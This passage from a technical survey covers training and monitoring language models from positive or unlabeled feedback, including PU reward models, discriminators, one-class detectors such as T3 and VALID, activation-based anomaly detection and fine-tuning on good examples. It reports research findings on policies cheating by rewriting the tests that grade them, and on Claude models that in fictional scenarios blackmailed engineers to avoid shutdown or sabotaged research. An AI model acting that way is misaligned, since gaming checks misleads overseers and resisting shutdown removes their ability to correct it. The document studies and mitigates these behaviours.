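On the lifting task, the reward model alone predicted rewards that were too high. Adding a classifier that treated all the policy's experience as negative made them too low, because it also rejected situations where the reward model was reliable. The PU version had the smallest errors, and the resulting policy performed about as well as one trained on the true reward. Its performance stayed near that level when the researchers gave nearby objects different shapes in the training examples than in the policy's environment, a difference that would have let a classifier easily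 tell the two sources apart.

These results depended on the prior, the assumed share of successes, which plays the role of α. The discriminator classified everything as a failure when the prior was too low and as a success when it was too high. Xu and Denil found by trial and error that 0.5 worked best for lifting. They report that the best value varies with the task and the number of demonstrations, which suggests that the prior served partly as a tuning parameter.

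Xu and Denil also kept the prior fixed throughout training, although they acknowledge the share of successes should rise as the policy improves. Suppose a developer fixes α at 0.6 and the policy improves until 75% of its outputs are good. For a perfect classifier, U₋ is now 0.75 and α · G₋ is still 0.6, so the formula gives a loss of 0.15 on bad outputs when the true loss is zero. The classifier can lower this by rejecting good outputs, up to 1,500 in every 10,000. This is a milder form of the original flaw, and only a new estimate of α removes it. They suggest a schedule or a running estimate as future work.

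### Learning from a fixed log

*Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (Żołna, Novikov and colleagues, 2020) adapts the approach to stored data because robots are slow and expensive to run. The method trains a reward model on demonstrations and unlabeled episodes, uses it to score the entire log, and trains a policy without new interaction. The policy imitates a logged action only if a second network predicts that the action will lead to more reward than the policy's own choice. To limit memorization, the reward model trains on only half of the unlabeled episodes.

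The robot experiments used 8,000 simulated episodes for each of four tasks. The researchers drew the demonstrations at random from the successful episodes, so SCAR held across episodes by design. An episode lasts 400 steps and earns a point for each step at which the task is solved. The scores for two of the tasks were:

| Training method | Sliding a block | Stacking |
|---|---|---|
| Imitate demonstrations only | 181 | 129 |
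| Imitate all episodes | 103 | 210 |
| Reward 1 for demonstrations, 0 for the rest | 58 | 208 |
| Reward model that counts unlabeled as bad | 173 | 232 |
| Reward model with PU correction | 214 | 257 |
| True rewards | 312 | 300 |

The third row shows what a fully memorized reward model would achieve, since such a model would give exactly the rewards used in that row. The PU correction improved on the naive reward model in both tasks, but it closed only about a third of the gap between that model and true rewards. The correction helped in three of the four tasks overall.

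Żołna and colleagues set the prior to 0.5 throughout. They state that about 25% of the robot episodes were successful, although the number of demonstrations they drew implies a rate between 32% and 60%. By either estimate, the prior was wrong for some tasks, but the method still helped. This is consistent with Kiryo and colleagues' finding that setting the prior somewhat too high does limited harm.

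### Discriminators for language models

Several recent methods train language models with a discriminator that separates expert answers from the model's own. Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, use one to teach reasoning without an automatic check of the answers. They found that a discriminator judging single answers gave noisier rewards as the model approached the expert. So they use a critic that compares an expert answer with the model's answer to the same question and must either pick the expert's or declare a tie.

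On a set of math problems, a 7-billion-parameter model reached 57.5% accuracy with this method. The best alternative without an answer checker reached 49.3%, and training with a checker reached 66.2%. Removing the tie option lowered a smaller model's accuracy from 41.3% to 38.6%, and judging answers one at a time lowered it to 36.9%.

Allowing ties lets the critic rate a policy answer as equal to the expert's, which partly addresses the flaw that Xu and Denil described. But the critic still gets a higher reward for identifying the expert's answer. In the math experiments, this was 1 point, compared with 0.55 for a tie, so its best strategy is to declare a tie unless it has more than a 55% chance of picking correctly. If formatting reveals which answer is the expert's, a correct policy answer still loses. A tie also doesn't show that the policy's answer is correct. The critic eventually declared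 a tie in about 70% of comparisons, while the smaller model solved only 41% of the test problems, so many ties probably went to wrong answers.

*Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) uses an automatic check for correctness, so the discriminator only has to judge whether a passing answer resembles a human one. The policy's reward is the discriminator's score if the output passes the check and zero if it fails. In a bug-fixing task, this raised accuracy from 50% to 65% while keeping edits as small as human ones. The discriminator alone did not improve accuracy, which is direct evidence that resemblance to good examples can be a poor measure of quality.

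Counting the policy's outputs as negative also has an advantage. In another task from Damani and colleagues, the policy could cheat by rewriting the test that graded it. With the automatic check alone, it cheated in over 96% of cases. With the discriminator added, cheating rose briefly and then fell to about 1%, even though 10% of the demonstrations contained cheating. They think that once cheating became common, the discriminator learned to associate it with the policy. But a discriminator penalizes whatever the policy does more often than the experts, so it can also do harm by penalizing behavior that is merely different. For example, a discriminator given full stories instead of summaries of plot and style relied on length, and the length of the policy's stories swung widely.

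Response length was also a problem in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal, 2026). GPT-5.1 wrote the paper's 4,000 demonstrations. The discriminator takes only eight features of a response as input, including its length and another model's ratings of its helpfulness and harmlessness. With so few features, the discriminator can't easily memorize individual conversations, but it can still use a difference that holds across the whole dataset.

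When the researchers trained the discriminator once and froze it, the policy's responses grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens because longer responses scored higher. A judge model preferred the resulting policy to the original model in 58.1% of decided comparisons, down from 79.0% before this training. Retraining the discriminator on recent outputs kept responses near 648 tokens and raised the preference rate to 85.8%. When they removed length from the features, freezing the discriminator made almost no difference (83.7% against 84.6%), so choosing the features well can matter as much as retraining.

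Wiliński and colleagues also found that distinguishing expert responses from a policy's responses is easier than choosing among the policy's own. Their discriminators scored a random expert response above a random policy response 83% to 91% of the time. But when they used the discriminators to pick the best of 16 candidates, the judge preferred the pick to a random candidate in only 58% of decided comparisons. They suggest that the candidates were too similar for selection to help much. A reward model can also distinguish expert from policy responses by style alone, so doing this well is weak evidence that it recognizes good behavior.

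All three methods count the policy's outputs as negatives when they train the discriminator, so Xu and Denil's objection applies to all of them. Ties, automatic checks and restricted features reduce the problem, but none of the three papers tests the non-negative PU correction. *Positive-Unlabeled Reinforcement Learning Distillation for On-Premise Small Models* (2026) is closer to what Xu and Denil propose. It takes one answer from a stronger model as the positive and treats the small model's samples as unlabeled, since some may be just as good. The small model then scores its samples using the stronger model's answer as a reference, and learns from the resulting ranking. This avoids marking every sample as bad, but it relies on the small model's ability to recognize a good answer.

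Even with the positive-unlabeled (PU) correction, a discriminator could recognize experts by their writing style, so the policy's own answers, once labeled good, are safer positive examples than answers written by experts.

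## Using good examples alone to flag unusual behavior

PU methods compare the good conversations with an unlabeled pool, but some developers don't have one. A product that has not launched has no traffic, and a hospital may delete its chatbot's conversations for privacy. Even when a pool exists, it may not help if future failures don't resemble anything in it. If attackers invent a new way to trick the model next month, a classifier trained on this month's log may not score their conversations as bad.

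One-class methods model what good conversations look like, using good examples alone, and flag whatever departs from that pattern. Engineers use the same approach to monitor helicopter gearboxes, which produce many healthy readings but rarely fail.

### How one-class detectors work

Most of these detectors start with an encoder, a neural network that turns a text into a list of numbers called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings. Each conversation becomes a point in a space of perhaps a thousand dimensions.

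A density model estimates how closely the good examples are packed around each point, and flags points in sparse regions. The simplest version fits a Gaussian, a bell-shaped cloud with center μ and covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the features vary and how they vary together. The anomaly score of a new point x is its Mahalanobis distance from the center:

√((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

Σ⁻¹ gives more weight to deviations in directions where good conversations vary little. For example, if the length of good answers has a standard deviation of 100 words, an answer 100 words longer than average is unremarkable, but if the number of exclamation marks has a standard deviation of 0.5, an answer with three more than average is six standard deviations above the mean.

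Nearest-neighbor methods measure the distance from a new conversation to, for example, its fifth-closest good example. They can handle good conversations that form separate clusters, such as recipes and refusals, because they do not assume that all good examples belong to one cluster.

A one-class support vector machine (SVM) draws a boundary around the good examples. The developer sets a parameter, ν, that caps the share of training examples outside the boundary. With ν = 0.05, the boundary can exclude up to 5% of them, so it doesn't have to expand to include a few mislabeled conversations.

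All three methods assume that bad behavior lies where good examples are rare. Bayes' rule shows what this leaves out:

Pr(good | x) = α · p(x | good) / (α · p(x | good) + (1 − α) · p(x | bad))

The term p(x | good) is how common conversations like x are among good conversations, and p(x | bad) is how common they are among bad ones. A one-class detector estimates only p(x | good). It ranks conversations correctly if bad behavior is spread evenly over all possible conversations, but it can rank them wrongly if bad behavior is concentrated where good behavior is also common. An unlabeled pool supplies the missing information because it can be used to estimate how common x is in the whole population, which is the denominator in Bayes' rule.

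In the log with unit conversions, health answers and garbled replies, a one-class detector has the same weakness as the search for reliable negatives. It flags the garbled replies but passes the bad health answers, because health answers make up 40% of the labeled conversations. Without an unlabeled pool, the detector has to rely on some assumption, because Karbasi and colleagues proved that perfect detection from correct examples alone is impossible for most lists of candidate rules.

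### When foreign data looks more likely than the training data

Density models can fail even when the bad examples look nothing like the good ones. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a neural density model on small photographs of animals and vehicles, then tested it on photographs of house numbers. The model assigned the house numbers higher likelihoods than new photographs of animals and vehicles. The house numbers needed 2.39 bits per dimension and the new animal and vehicle photographs needed 3.46, where fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. With 3,072 dimensions per image, the gap is about 3,300 bits, so a likelihood threshold would tend to flag the animals and vehicles before the house numbers. Two other kinds of density model behaved the same way, and averaging five models made almost no difference.

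Their explanation is that the two sets of images have similar average pixel values, but the house numbers vary less, so they sit inside the cloud of training images. A Gaussian's density is highest at its center, yet in high dimensions almost no samples fall there. With 1,000 dimensions and a standard deviation of 1 in each, the density at the center is e⁵⁰⁰ times the density at a typical sample, but nearly all samples lie about 32 units away. Making data blander moves it toward the center, and the researchers raised the likelihood of images just by graying them. Images of one flat color scored highest. Language models are density models too, and a reply that repeats a stock phrase can get a high probability because each repetition makes the next one easier to predict.

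*A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (2024) adds that a region can have very high density but so little volume that the model almost never generates anything from it. (OOD, or out-of-distribution, means unlike the training data.) Its method therefore accepts an example only if the likelihood is high and the surrounding region holds a meaningful share of the probability. Kim (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, distorts each input before scoring it, with more distortion for inputs that are less similar to a stored set of good examples. Familiar inputs then score higher than unfamiliar ones, as expected, even when the density model receives only noise in place of the image. This suggests that much of the improvement comes from the comparison with stored examples.

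*Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) shows that even a perfect density model would not settle what is unusual, because density depends on how the data is represented. Suppose the lengths of good answers are spread evenly from 1 to 1,000 words. When length is measured in words, no length is rarer than another. On a logarithmic scale, the range from 1 to 10 words is as wide as the range from 100 to 1,000 but holds about 1% as many answers, so a density threshold would flag short answers. Choosing an encoder also means choosing a representation, so it affects which answers count as unusual.

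### Setting a threshold

A developer can choose a threshold without any bad examples. In the running example, the developer might fit a detector to 1,000 of the labeled conversations, score the other 500, and set the threshold so that 25 of those scores exceed it. The detector should then flag 5% of good conversations, give or take two percentage points.

This works only if the labeled conversations are representative of all good ones. In the earlier example, where users labeled 1,100 chats and 400 factual answers, suppose the detector flags 2% of good chats and 13% of good factual answers. It then flags 5% of the labeled conversations but 9% of all good ones, because factual answers make up a much larger share of good conversations than of labeled ones.

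The threshold alone does not determine the miss rate, the share of bad conversations that the detector passes. If all 4,000 bad conversations are garbled, the detector may catch nearly every one. If they look just like the good ones, it will catch 5% of them (200) and also flag 300 good ones. The 500 held-out conversations have the same scores in both cases, so estimating the miss rate requires bad examples, or unlabeled traffic together with a value for α.

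### Trust The Typical

Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust The Typical*, report that a one-class detector can outperform safety classifiers trained on harmful examples. Their detector, T3, screens prompts. It learns from about 40,000 prompts, mostly from public collections of chatbot instructions such as Alpaca and Dolly, and scores a new prompt as follows:

1. Three encoders each turn the prompt into an embedding.
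2. Around each safe prompt, T3 draws a ball just large enough to reach its k nearest safe neighbors. It records whether the new prompt falls inside any of these balls, and how many of them contain it.
3. T3 draws a similar ball around the new prompt, this time reaching its k nearest neighbors among the other prompts being tested. It records whether any safe prompt falls inside, and what share of the safe prompts do.
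4. These four features from each of three encoders make 12 numbers. A one-class SVM or a mixture of Gaussians, fitted only to the features of safe prompts, converts them into an anomaly score.

On OffensEval, a benchmark of offensive social media posts, T3 flagged 2.0% of safe prompts at the threshold that caught 95% of the offensive posts. Ganguly and colleagues compare this with 75.2% for DuoGuard, a classifier they call the best baseline. But their results include lower rates for two other tools, 53.2% for PolyGuard and 51.7% for Perspective API, both still far higher than T3's.

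Finding the threshold for 95% detection requires harmful examples. A developer with only good examples could set T3's threshold to give a 2% false alarm rate, but would not know that this threshold catches 95% of offensive posts.

### Detecting harm or detecting the source

The safe texts in this test were instructions to a chatbot, and the harmful ones were social media posts, so a detector that recognized social media posts would do very well without any information about offensiveness. The obvious check is to count how many of OffensEval's inoffensive posts T3 flags, but Ganguly and colleagues do not report that number.

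T3 did much worse when the harmful texts were also requests to a chatbot. When set to catch 95% of harmful texts, it flagged about 16% of safe prompts on the AdvBench set and between 45% and 88% on five other sets. The competing tools also did poorly on those five, though on three of them at least one beat T3. These results would be expected if T3 relies partly on the style of a text.

WildGuardMix contains both harmful and harmless prompts, so it could have shown whether T3 detects harm or only a difference in source. But Ganguly and colleagues again took the safe prompts from the instruction collections instead of WildGuardMix. They also counted every adversarially worded prompt as harmful, including those that annotators had marked harmless. On the human-annotated part, T3's false alarm rate was 37% to 38%, compared with 60% for the best alternative, but some of the prompts it was counted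 as correct for flagging were unusual rather than harmful.

The over-refusal test comes closer to holding the source of the prompts constant. OR-Bench contains safe prompts that chatbots often refuse because they sound dangerous, and toxic prompts that chatbots should refuse. At 95% detection, T3 flagged 22% to 25% of the safe prompts, while LlamaGuard, a classifier trained on labeled safe and unsafe examples, flagged 15%. T3 had also trained on 3,500 of OR-Bench's safe prompts, so we can't infer from this result how a detector trained on general instructions would treat them. Still, T3 scored a random toxic prompt as more unusual than a random safe one 91% to 93% of the time, which is evidence that it can detect more than a prompt's source.

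The test most relevant to a developer judging a chatbot's answers used hh-rlhf, an Anthropic dataset that pairs a response people preferred with one they rejected. With the preferred responses as good examples, neither T3 nor any other method did significantly better than chance. Ganguly and colleagues attribute this to the data, since the preferred responses contain a lot of profanity and the two responses in a pair may differ by a single word. They reasonably conclude that the method depends on carefully chosen safe examples, but choosing examples carefully would not make a wrong answer look different from a right one.

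T3's accuracy also depends on which prompts it scores together. Removing the features from step 3 raised false alarms from under 2% to between 21% and 35%. Offensive posts resemble one another, so in a batch with many of them, each has close neighbors and a small ball with few safe prompts inside it. A single offensive post in ordinary traffic would have more distant neighbors and a larger ball, so it would probably look less unusual. Larger encoders also raised T3's false alarm rate on OffensEval from 2% to between 28% and 41%. A developer should test such a detector on their own traffic, in realistic batches, before trusting a published figure.

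### Bounding off-topic answers

Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, use good examples for a narrower purpose, keeping a chatbot on topic, and obtain a guarantee that holds for every possible prompt. Their method, VALID, adds a small guide model trained only on text from the intended domain. The guide never sees the user's prompt. When the main model proposes a response y to a prompt x, VALID accepts it only if

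log₂ (L(y | x) / G(y)) ≤ k · N

where L(y | x) is the main model's probability for the response, G(y) is the guide's, N is the response's length in tokens (words or pieces of words), and k is a threshold. After a rejection the main model tries again, up to T times in total, and then VALID declines to answer.

The guarantee follows in two steps. On any one try, the user can receive y only if the main model proposes it, which happens with probability L(y | x), and VALID accepts it, which requires L(y | x) to be at most 2^(kN) · G(y). Over T tries, the chance that the user receives y is therefore at most

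T · 2^(kN) · G(y)

The prompt does not appear in this bound, so no clever wording can raise it.

Suppose the main model gives each token of two responses a probability of 0.1, while the guide gives 0.05 to each token of the on-topic response and 0.01 to each token of the off-topic one. The per-token ratios are 2 and 10. With k = 2, VALID allows a ratio of up to 4, so it accepts the first response and rejects the second. If the off-topic response has 20 tokens and VALID allows one try, the bound is (4 × 0.01)²⁰, or about 10⁻²⁸. The ratio also avoids some of the trouble with raw likelihood, because both models tend to give stock phrases a high probability.

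Emde and colleagues first set k from on-topic text alone, so that VALID rejected 10% of it. In tests on Shakespeare, computer science news and medical questions, the bound was below 10⁻¹⁰ for 95% of off-topic samples. Tighter guarantees reduced accuracy. On a medical benchmark, the main model alone answered 73.4% of questions correctly. The share answered correctly and accepted by VALID was 66.7% with a bound of 10⁻⁵ on every off-topic sample and 47.7% with a bound of 10⁻¹⁰.

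These bounds apply to individual responses. If each of a million off-topic responses has a bound of 10⁻⁵, the bounds add up to 10, which is too high to limit the probability of producing any off-topic response. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot add up the bounds for every unwanted response, so they check a finite sample instead.

A model can also stay on topic and still behave badly. The VALID paper gives the example of a tax chatbot for which "Once a year" is a normal answer. Because the guide does not see the prompt, VALID might accept the same answer to a question about how often to shower. The paper adds that the guide may not distinguish similar sentences with opposite meanings, so VALID probably cannot align a model. For instance, a guide trained on the pharmacy's good conversations might give a wrong dose nearly the same probability as the right one.

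### Looking at activations instead of text

A bad answer that reads like a good one may still come from different computations inside the model. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a 2022 proposal from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes a hypothetical model that predicts what security cameras will show of a diamond in a vault. The cameras will show a diamond both if the diamond stays there and if a thief tampers with them. ARC wants to tell these cases apart by detecting when the model reaches its prediction in an unusual way.

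*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) tests a simple version of this approach. Its models answer correctly when the prompt mentions Alice and use a faulty rule when it mentions Bob. A detector fits a Gaussian to readings from the model's layers on the trusted examples, which are easy questions with Alice. It then uses Mahalanobis distance from that Gaussian to separate hard questions with Bob from hard questions with Alice.

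Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) of EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, tested a wide range of such detectors in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. Many worked well on arithmetic, but none worked across all models and tasks, and on several tasks they performed close to chance. The researchers also suspected that detectors were picking up the names themselves, much as T3 may pick up the source of a text. When they replaced the two names with many and tested on new ones, detection improved on only one task and became much worse on many. Detectors that also used unlabeled test data did modestly better, so a pool of such data is worth using if one exists.

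Some of the failures happened because one model, Llama 3.1 8B, had learned the faulty rules less strongly. But EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2* reports that this model still clearly behaved unusually on tasks where detection was poor. The group put the work on hold. Its earlier post, *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update*, found that methods based on how activations affect the output did not consistently beat methods that look only at the activations.

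*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports that its detector's performance declines only gradually when up to 5% of the trusted examples contain the behavior it should flag. A developer who treats answers praised by users as trusted examples would need that tolerance, because users occasionally praise bad answers.

### Unusual good behavior and ordinary-looking bad behavior

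One-class detectors flag good conversations that are rare. Suppose 60 of the 6,000 good conversations are in Welsh. A detector could flag all 60 and still have an overall false alarm rate of 5%, so the developer should check the rate separately for each language and topic. The detector may also flag justified refusals if users never label them as good. Adding more Welsh conversations and justified refusals to the good examples reduces these false alarms, but it also makes the detector less likely to flag bad answers in Welsh and unjustified refusals.

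Detectors trained only on good examples also miss bad conversations that look ordinary, such as a confident answer with the wrong dose. Adding more good examples does not help, because every correct answer about doses makes the wrong one look more typical. Catching the error requires other information, such as a drug database or a pharmacist's review.

Treating a flag as a reason for review is safer than treating it as a negative label. Each review either confirms that a conversation is bad or yields a good example of a kind the detector lacked. Reviewers should also read a random sample of unflagged conversations, because the failures the detector misses appear only there.

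## Fine-tuning only on good conversations

Many developers who have only good labels run supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the labeled good conversations (1,500 in the running example) and ignore the rest, without using detectors or corrections. The policy then learns both which answers are good and which good answers people tend to label.

### What the policy learns to imitate

SFT raises the average log-probability of the labeled responses. With unlimited data, a flexible enough model does this best by producing each response as often as it appears among the labeled responses to that prompt. Bayes' rule gives that frequency:

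p(response | prompt, labeled) = p(response | prompt) × Pr(labeled | prompt, response) / Pr(labeled | prompt)

The first factor describes the model that wrote the log. If nobody labels a bad response as good, the chance of a label is the chance that the response is good times its propensity. The denominator is the same for every response to a prompt, so

p(response | prompt, labeled) ∝ p(response | prompt) × Pr(good | prompt, response) × propensity

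where ∝ means "is proportional to". Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from negative feedback, or positive feedback or both*, derive the same expression with "success" in place of "labeled". They show that with yes-or-no labels, training toward it amounts to SFT on the accepted responses.

Under SCAR, the propensity is constant and cancels, so the policy learns to respond like the logged model with its bad responses removed. Now suppose half of the good answers to a prompt are warm and half are plain, and users label the warm ones three times as often.

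| Response | Share of logged responses | Chance of a label | Product | Share after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good and warm | 30% | 0.375 | 0.1125 | 75% |
| Good and plain | 30% | 0.125 | 0.0375 | 25% |
| Bad | 40% | 0 | 0 | 0% |

The tuned policy gives warm answers 75% of the time. If the developer deploys it, collects new labels from the same users and trains again, the share of warm answers rises to 90%, and another round raises it to 96%. Propensity weighting would restore the even split, but only if the developer knows the propensities.

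The tuned policy gives 0% bad responses only if users never praise them. If users praised 5% of the bad responses, about 12% of the tuned policy's responses would be bad, still far below the original 40%.

### Prompts that drop out of training

Labels also determine which prompts the policy trains on:

p(prompt | labeled) ∝ p(prompt) × Pr(good | prompt) × average propensity of its good responses

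Suppose 500 of the 10,000 prompts call for a refusal and the model refused properly 400 times. Users rarely reward a refusal, as Meta found with heart reactions, so let the propensity be 0.005. The labeled set then contains about two refusals. These prompts make up 5% of the traffic but only 0.13% of the training data, and in nearly all the other examples the model does what the user asked. With unlimited data the policy would still learn to refuse, because a low propensity shared by all good responses to a prompt cancels out. With two examples, its behavior on these prompts depends on its earlier training and on what it generalizes from the other 1,498.

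Propensity weighting would count each of those two refusals 200 times, so the policy would mostly learn their wording. Writing good answers to a random sample of such prompts is a better remedy.

Difficult prompts also become scarce, even under SCAR. If two kinds of question get equal traffic, and the model answers one well 90% of the time and the other 10%, the easy kind appears nine times as often in the labeled set. Most of the SFT examples then cover what the model already does well.

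In fictional test scenarios, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute this largely to a gap in safety training, which consisted mostly of ordinary chats and had no examples of the model using tools as an agent. They think that where training data is sparse, a model falls back on what it learned in pretraining, including from science fiction about dangerous AI. In one of their tests, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

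### How imitation lowers bad responses

SFT never trains on bad responses, so it can make them less likely only by making something else more likely. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) work out how this happens at each word. A model gives every possible next word a raw score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Suppose a user has missed a pill, and the model's answer could continue with "ask" (your pharmacist), "check" (the leaflet) or "double" (the next dose). The table shows the relative changes in the logits under their training objective.

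| Next word | Probability | Change if "ask" is trained as good | Change if "double" is trained as bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| ask | 0.5 | +0.25 | +0.10 |
| check | 0.3 | −0.15 | +0.06 |
| double | 0.2 | −0.10 | −0.16 |

Training on "ask" lowers the probability of "check" more than that of "double", because "check" was more probable to begin with. If "check" appears in other labeled answers, those examples raise it again, while nothing raises "double". A large and varied set of good answers can therefore reduce bad responses quite well. A small set gives no way to tell a bad word from a good one that happens to be missing. Directly penalizing "double" lowers its probability and raises that of both good words.

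The objective in the table is the probability of the word, whereas SFT uses its logarithm. Taking the logarithm divides each update by the word's probability, so low-probability words get much larger updates. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2026) argues that this limits how well SFT generalizes, and cancels the effect by multiplying each word's loss by its current probability. This outperformed standard SFT in mathematics, code generation and tasks that combine text with images. However, it also shrinks the updates for good behavior that the model rarely shows, so it may be a poor way to teach a kind of refusal the model lacks.

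Leaving out negative examples makes training more stable. Training on them can lower the log-probability of a bad response without limit, and this can damage everything else the model writes. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) notes that removing negative examples puts an upper limit on the training objective. But the model then stays closer to whatever produced the data, so it can improve less before the developer has to collect new responses.

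### Training on positives, negatives or both

Zhu and colleagues compared training a model only on its correct solutions with training it only on its incorrect ones. They used Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, and 7,500 math problems. The model wrote eight solutions to each problem, and a program checked the final answers. The table gives the percentage of test problems with at least one correct attempt.

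| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Correct only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Incorrect only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| Both, standard method (PPO) | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |
| Both, correct solutions at weight 0.1 | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

With one attempt per problem, training only on correct solutions worked nearly as well as the alternatives on MATH and slightly better on AIME. With four or more attempts on MATH, however, the model trained this way did worse than the untrained model because its solutions had become too similar. The AIME differences are less certain because the test has only 30 problems, so a difference of ten percentage points is three problems.

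In theory, the two kinds of training have the same goal, because the probabilities of correct and incorrect solutions add up to one and raising one total lowers the other. The results probably differ because each update uses only eight solutions per problem. Training on the correct ones makes them more likely and makes correct solutions that weren't sampled less likely. A developer with one labeled answer per prompt has an even smaller sample. The loss of variety matters little for a chatbot that answers once, but it matters if the developer picks the best of several answers or needs varied responses for the next round of labeling.

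The difference was larger for a second model, Qwen3-4B, with its ability to reason at length before answering turned off. Training only on incorrect solutions raised its single-attempt score on MATH to 94.0%, close to the 94.5% it reached with reasoning turned on, while training only on correct solutions gave no improvement. But both models already had strong mathematical knowledge from earlier training, and negative examples mostly shift probability among answers a model is already likely to give. Training only on incorrect solutions also began to hurt performance after hundreds of updates. Training on both, with correct solutions at a tenth of the weight, avoided that decline.

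Abdolmaleki and colleagues found a much larger advantage for negative examples in a robot stacking task. They trained a network on all 140,000 stored episodes to predict future reward, then used its predictions to mark each action in the first 40,000 episodes as accepted or rejected.

| Training | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Imitate all episodes | 24 |
| Imitate accepted actions only | 27 |
| Imitate all episodes, with extra weight on accepted actions | 26 |
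| Imitate all episodes and penalize rejected actions | 77 |
| All three | 93 |

There were too few accepted actions to learn the task from, but the full log contained enough good behavior once the penalty had removed the bad. The researchers acknowledge that they built the dataset to make this effect strong. The developer with 1,500 labels is in a somewhat similar position, since three quarters of the good conversations are in the unlabeled pool. However, the developer has no comparable source of rejections.

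Their language experiment used Gemma 2B, a small Google model, and 500,000 prompts from real chats. For each prompt, a reward model ranked four responses, and the researchers treated the top two as good and the bottom two as bad. Training worked with either kind of feedback alone, but the model learned fastest with both. The model trained on both was also the quickest to exploit the reward model's mistakes, after which GPT-4, an independent judge, rated its answers lower. Training on bad responses alone worked only with a strong penalty for drifting from the original model, while training on good responses alone was stable with or without the penalty.

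All of these experiments labeled every response or action automatically. The math labels are the most trustworthy because a program can check a final answer. Programs can't check most advice or conversation this way, so the size of the gains from negatives may not carry over. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites work by Hamdan and Yuret showing that near misses teach a model substantially more than random wrong answers. A developer who can review only a few bad conversations therefore has reason to look for plausible failures before obvious ones.

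### When SFT becomes reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning on the labels would maximize the chance that a response earns one. Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, show that SFT on successful examples maximizes a lower bound on that objective. The reason is a simple inequality. Let r be a response's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the logged one. The reinforcement learning objective is the average of label × r over the log, and for any positive r,

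r ≥ 1 + ln r

Replacing r with the right-hand side gives a lower bound. Training can change only one part of this bound, the log-probability of the labeled responses, and SFT maximizes that part. The bound is exact when the policy has not changed (r = 1) and loosens as the policy moves further from its starting point.

Qin and Springenberg's remedy gives more weight to successful responses that the policy has made more probable. In a toy problem where pulling right is the best action and the data contain left and right pulls equally often, they found that SFT on the successes pulls right only two thirds of the time, while the weighted version always does. On the AIME 2024 math competition, a model trained with the weighted version solved 66.7% of the problems, more than one trained with ordinary SFT on the same data.

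This is an improvement when a label means that an answer is correct, but it can do harm when users choose what to label. In the warm and plain example, users label 15% of the logged policy's responses and 31% of the SFT policy's. They would label 37.5% of the responses from a policy that is always warm, so reinforcement learning on these labels would eliminate plain answers, while ordinary SFT keeps a quarter of its answers plain.

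### Good examples that explain themselves

Kutasov and colleagues found that the content of good examples can matter more than their number. They tested Claude Sonnet 4 on fictional scenarios that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. It misbehaved in 22% of them on average. They then fine-tuned it on different sets of good conversations.

| Training data | Size in tokens | Misbehavior |
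|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with more reasoning about ethics | 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The 15% comes from the approach most like SFT on labeled conversations. The researchers used a language model to filter about 10,000 transcripts, keeping only those in which the assistant resisted the temptation. All of these showed the right action in situations much like the test, yet misbehavior fell by only a third. Many of the transcripts ignored the bad option. For the 3% result, the researchers added instructions, such as to be transparent and respect rules, while generating the responses, and removed the instructions before training. These responses more often explained why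 the bad option was wrong.

In the advice conversations, the user has the dilemma and the assistant only gives guidance. Before training, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave. Without that rewriting, misbehavior was 19%, so the choice of topic did little by itself. The advice data also gave the best overall result on a broader automated audit. Training directly on dilemmas like those in the test improved the test score far more than it improved behavior elsewhere.

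The researchers also trained on text without chat demonstrations. They trained a pretrained model on documents about the constitution and fictional stories of AIs behaving well, then on ordinary chat examples. Blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In separate experiments with a smaller model, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

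These examples are all positive, but they contain information that a "good" label lacks. In Gold's game, the teacher can present correct sentences but can't state the rule. An answer that considers blackmail and explains why it is wrong states part of the rule, so it rules out some bad behavior much as an example labeled bad would. To write such answers, a developer needs a clear standard and a model or person able to apply it. Someone who has only 1,500 thumbs-up ratings would have to supply both.

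### Why the results on generalization differ

Other evidence is less encouraging. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) compares three copies of a model about the size of o4-mini. One was trained on 230,000 documents about AIs choosing well, another on the same number about AIs choosing badly, and the third on neither set. All three then went through the same training in mathematics, coding and reasoning.

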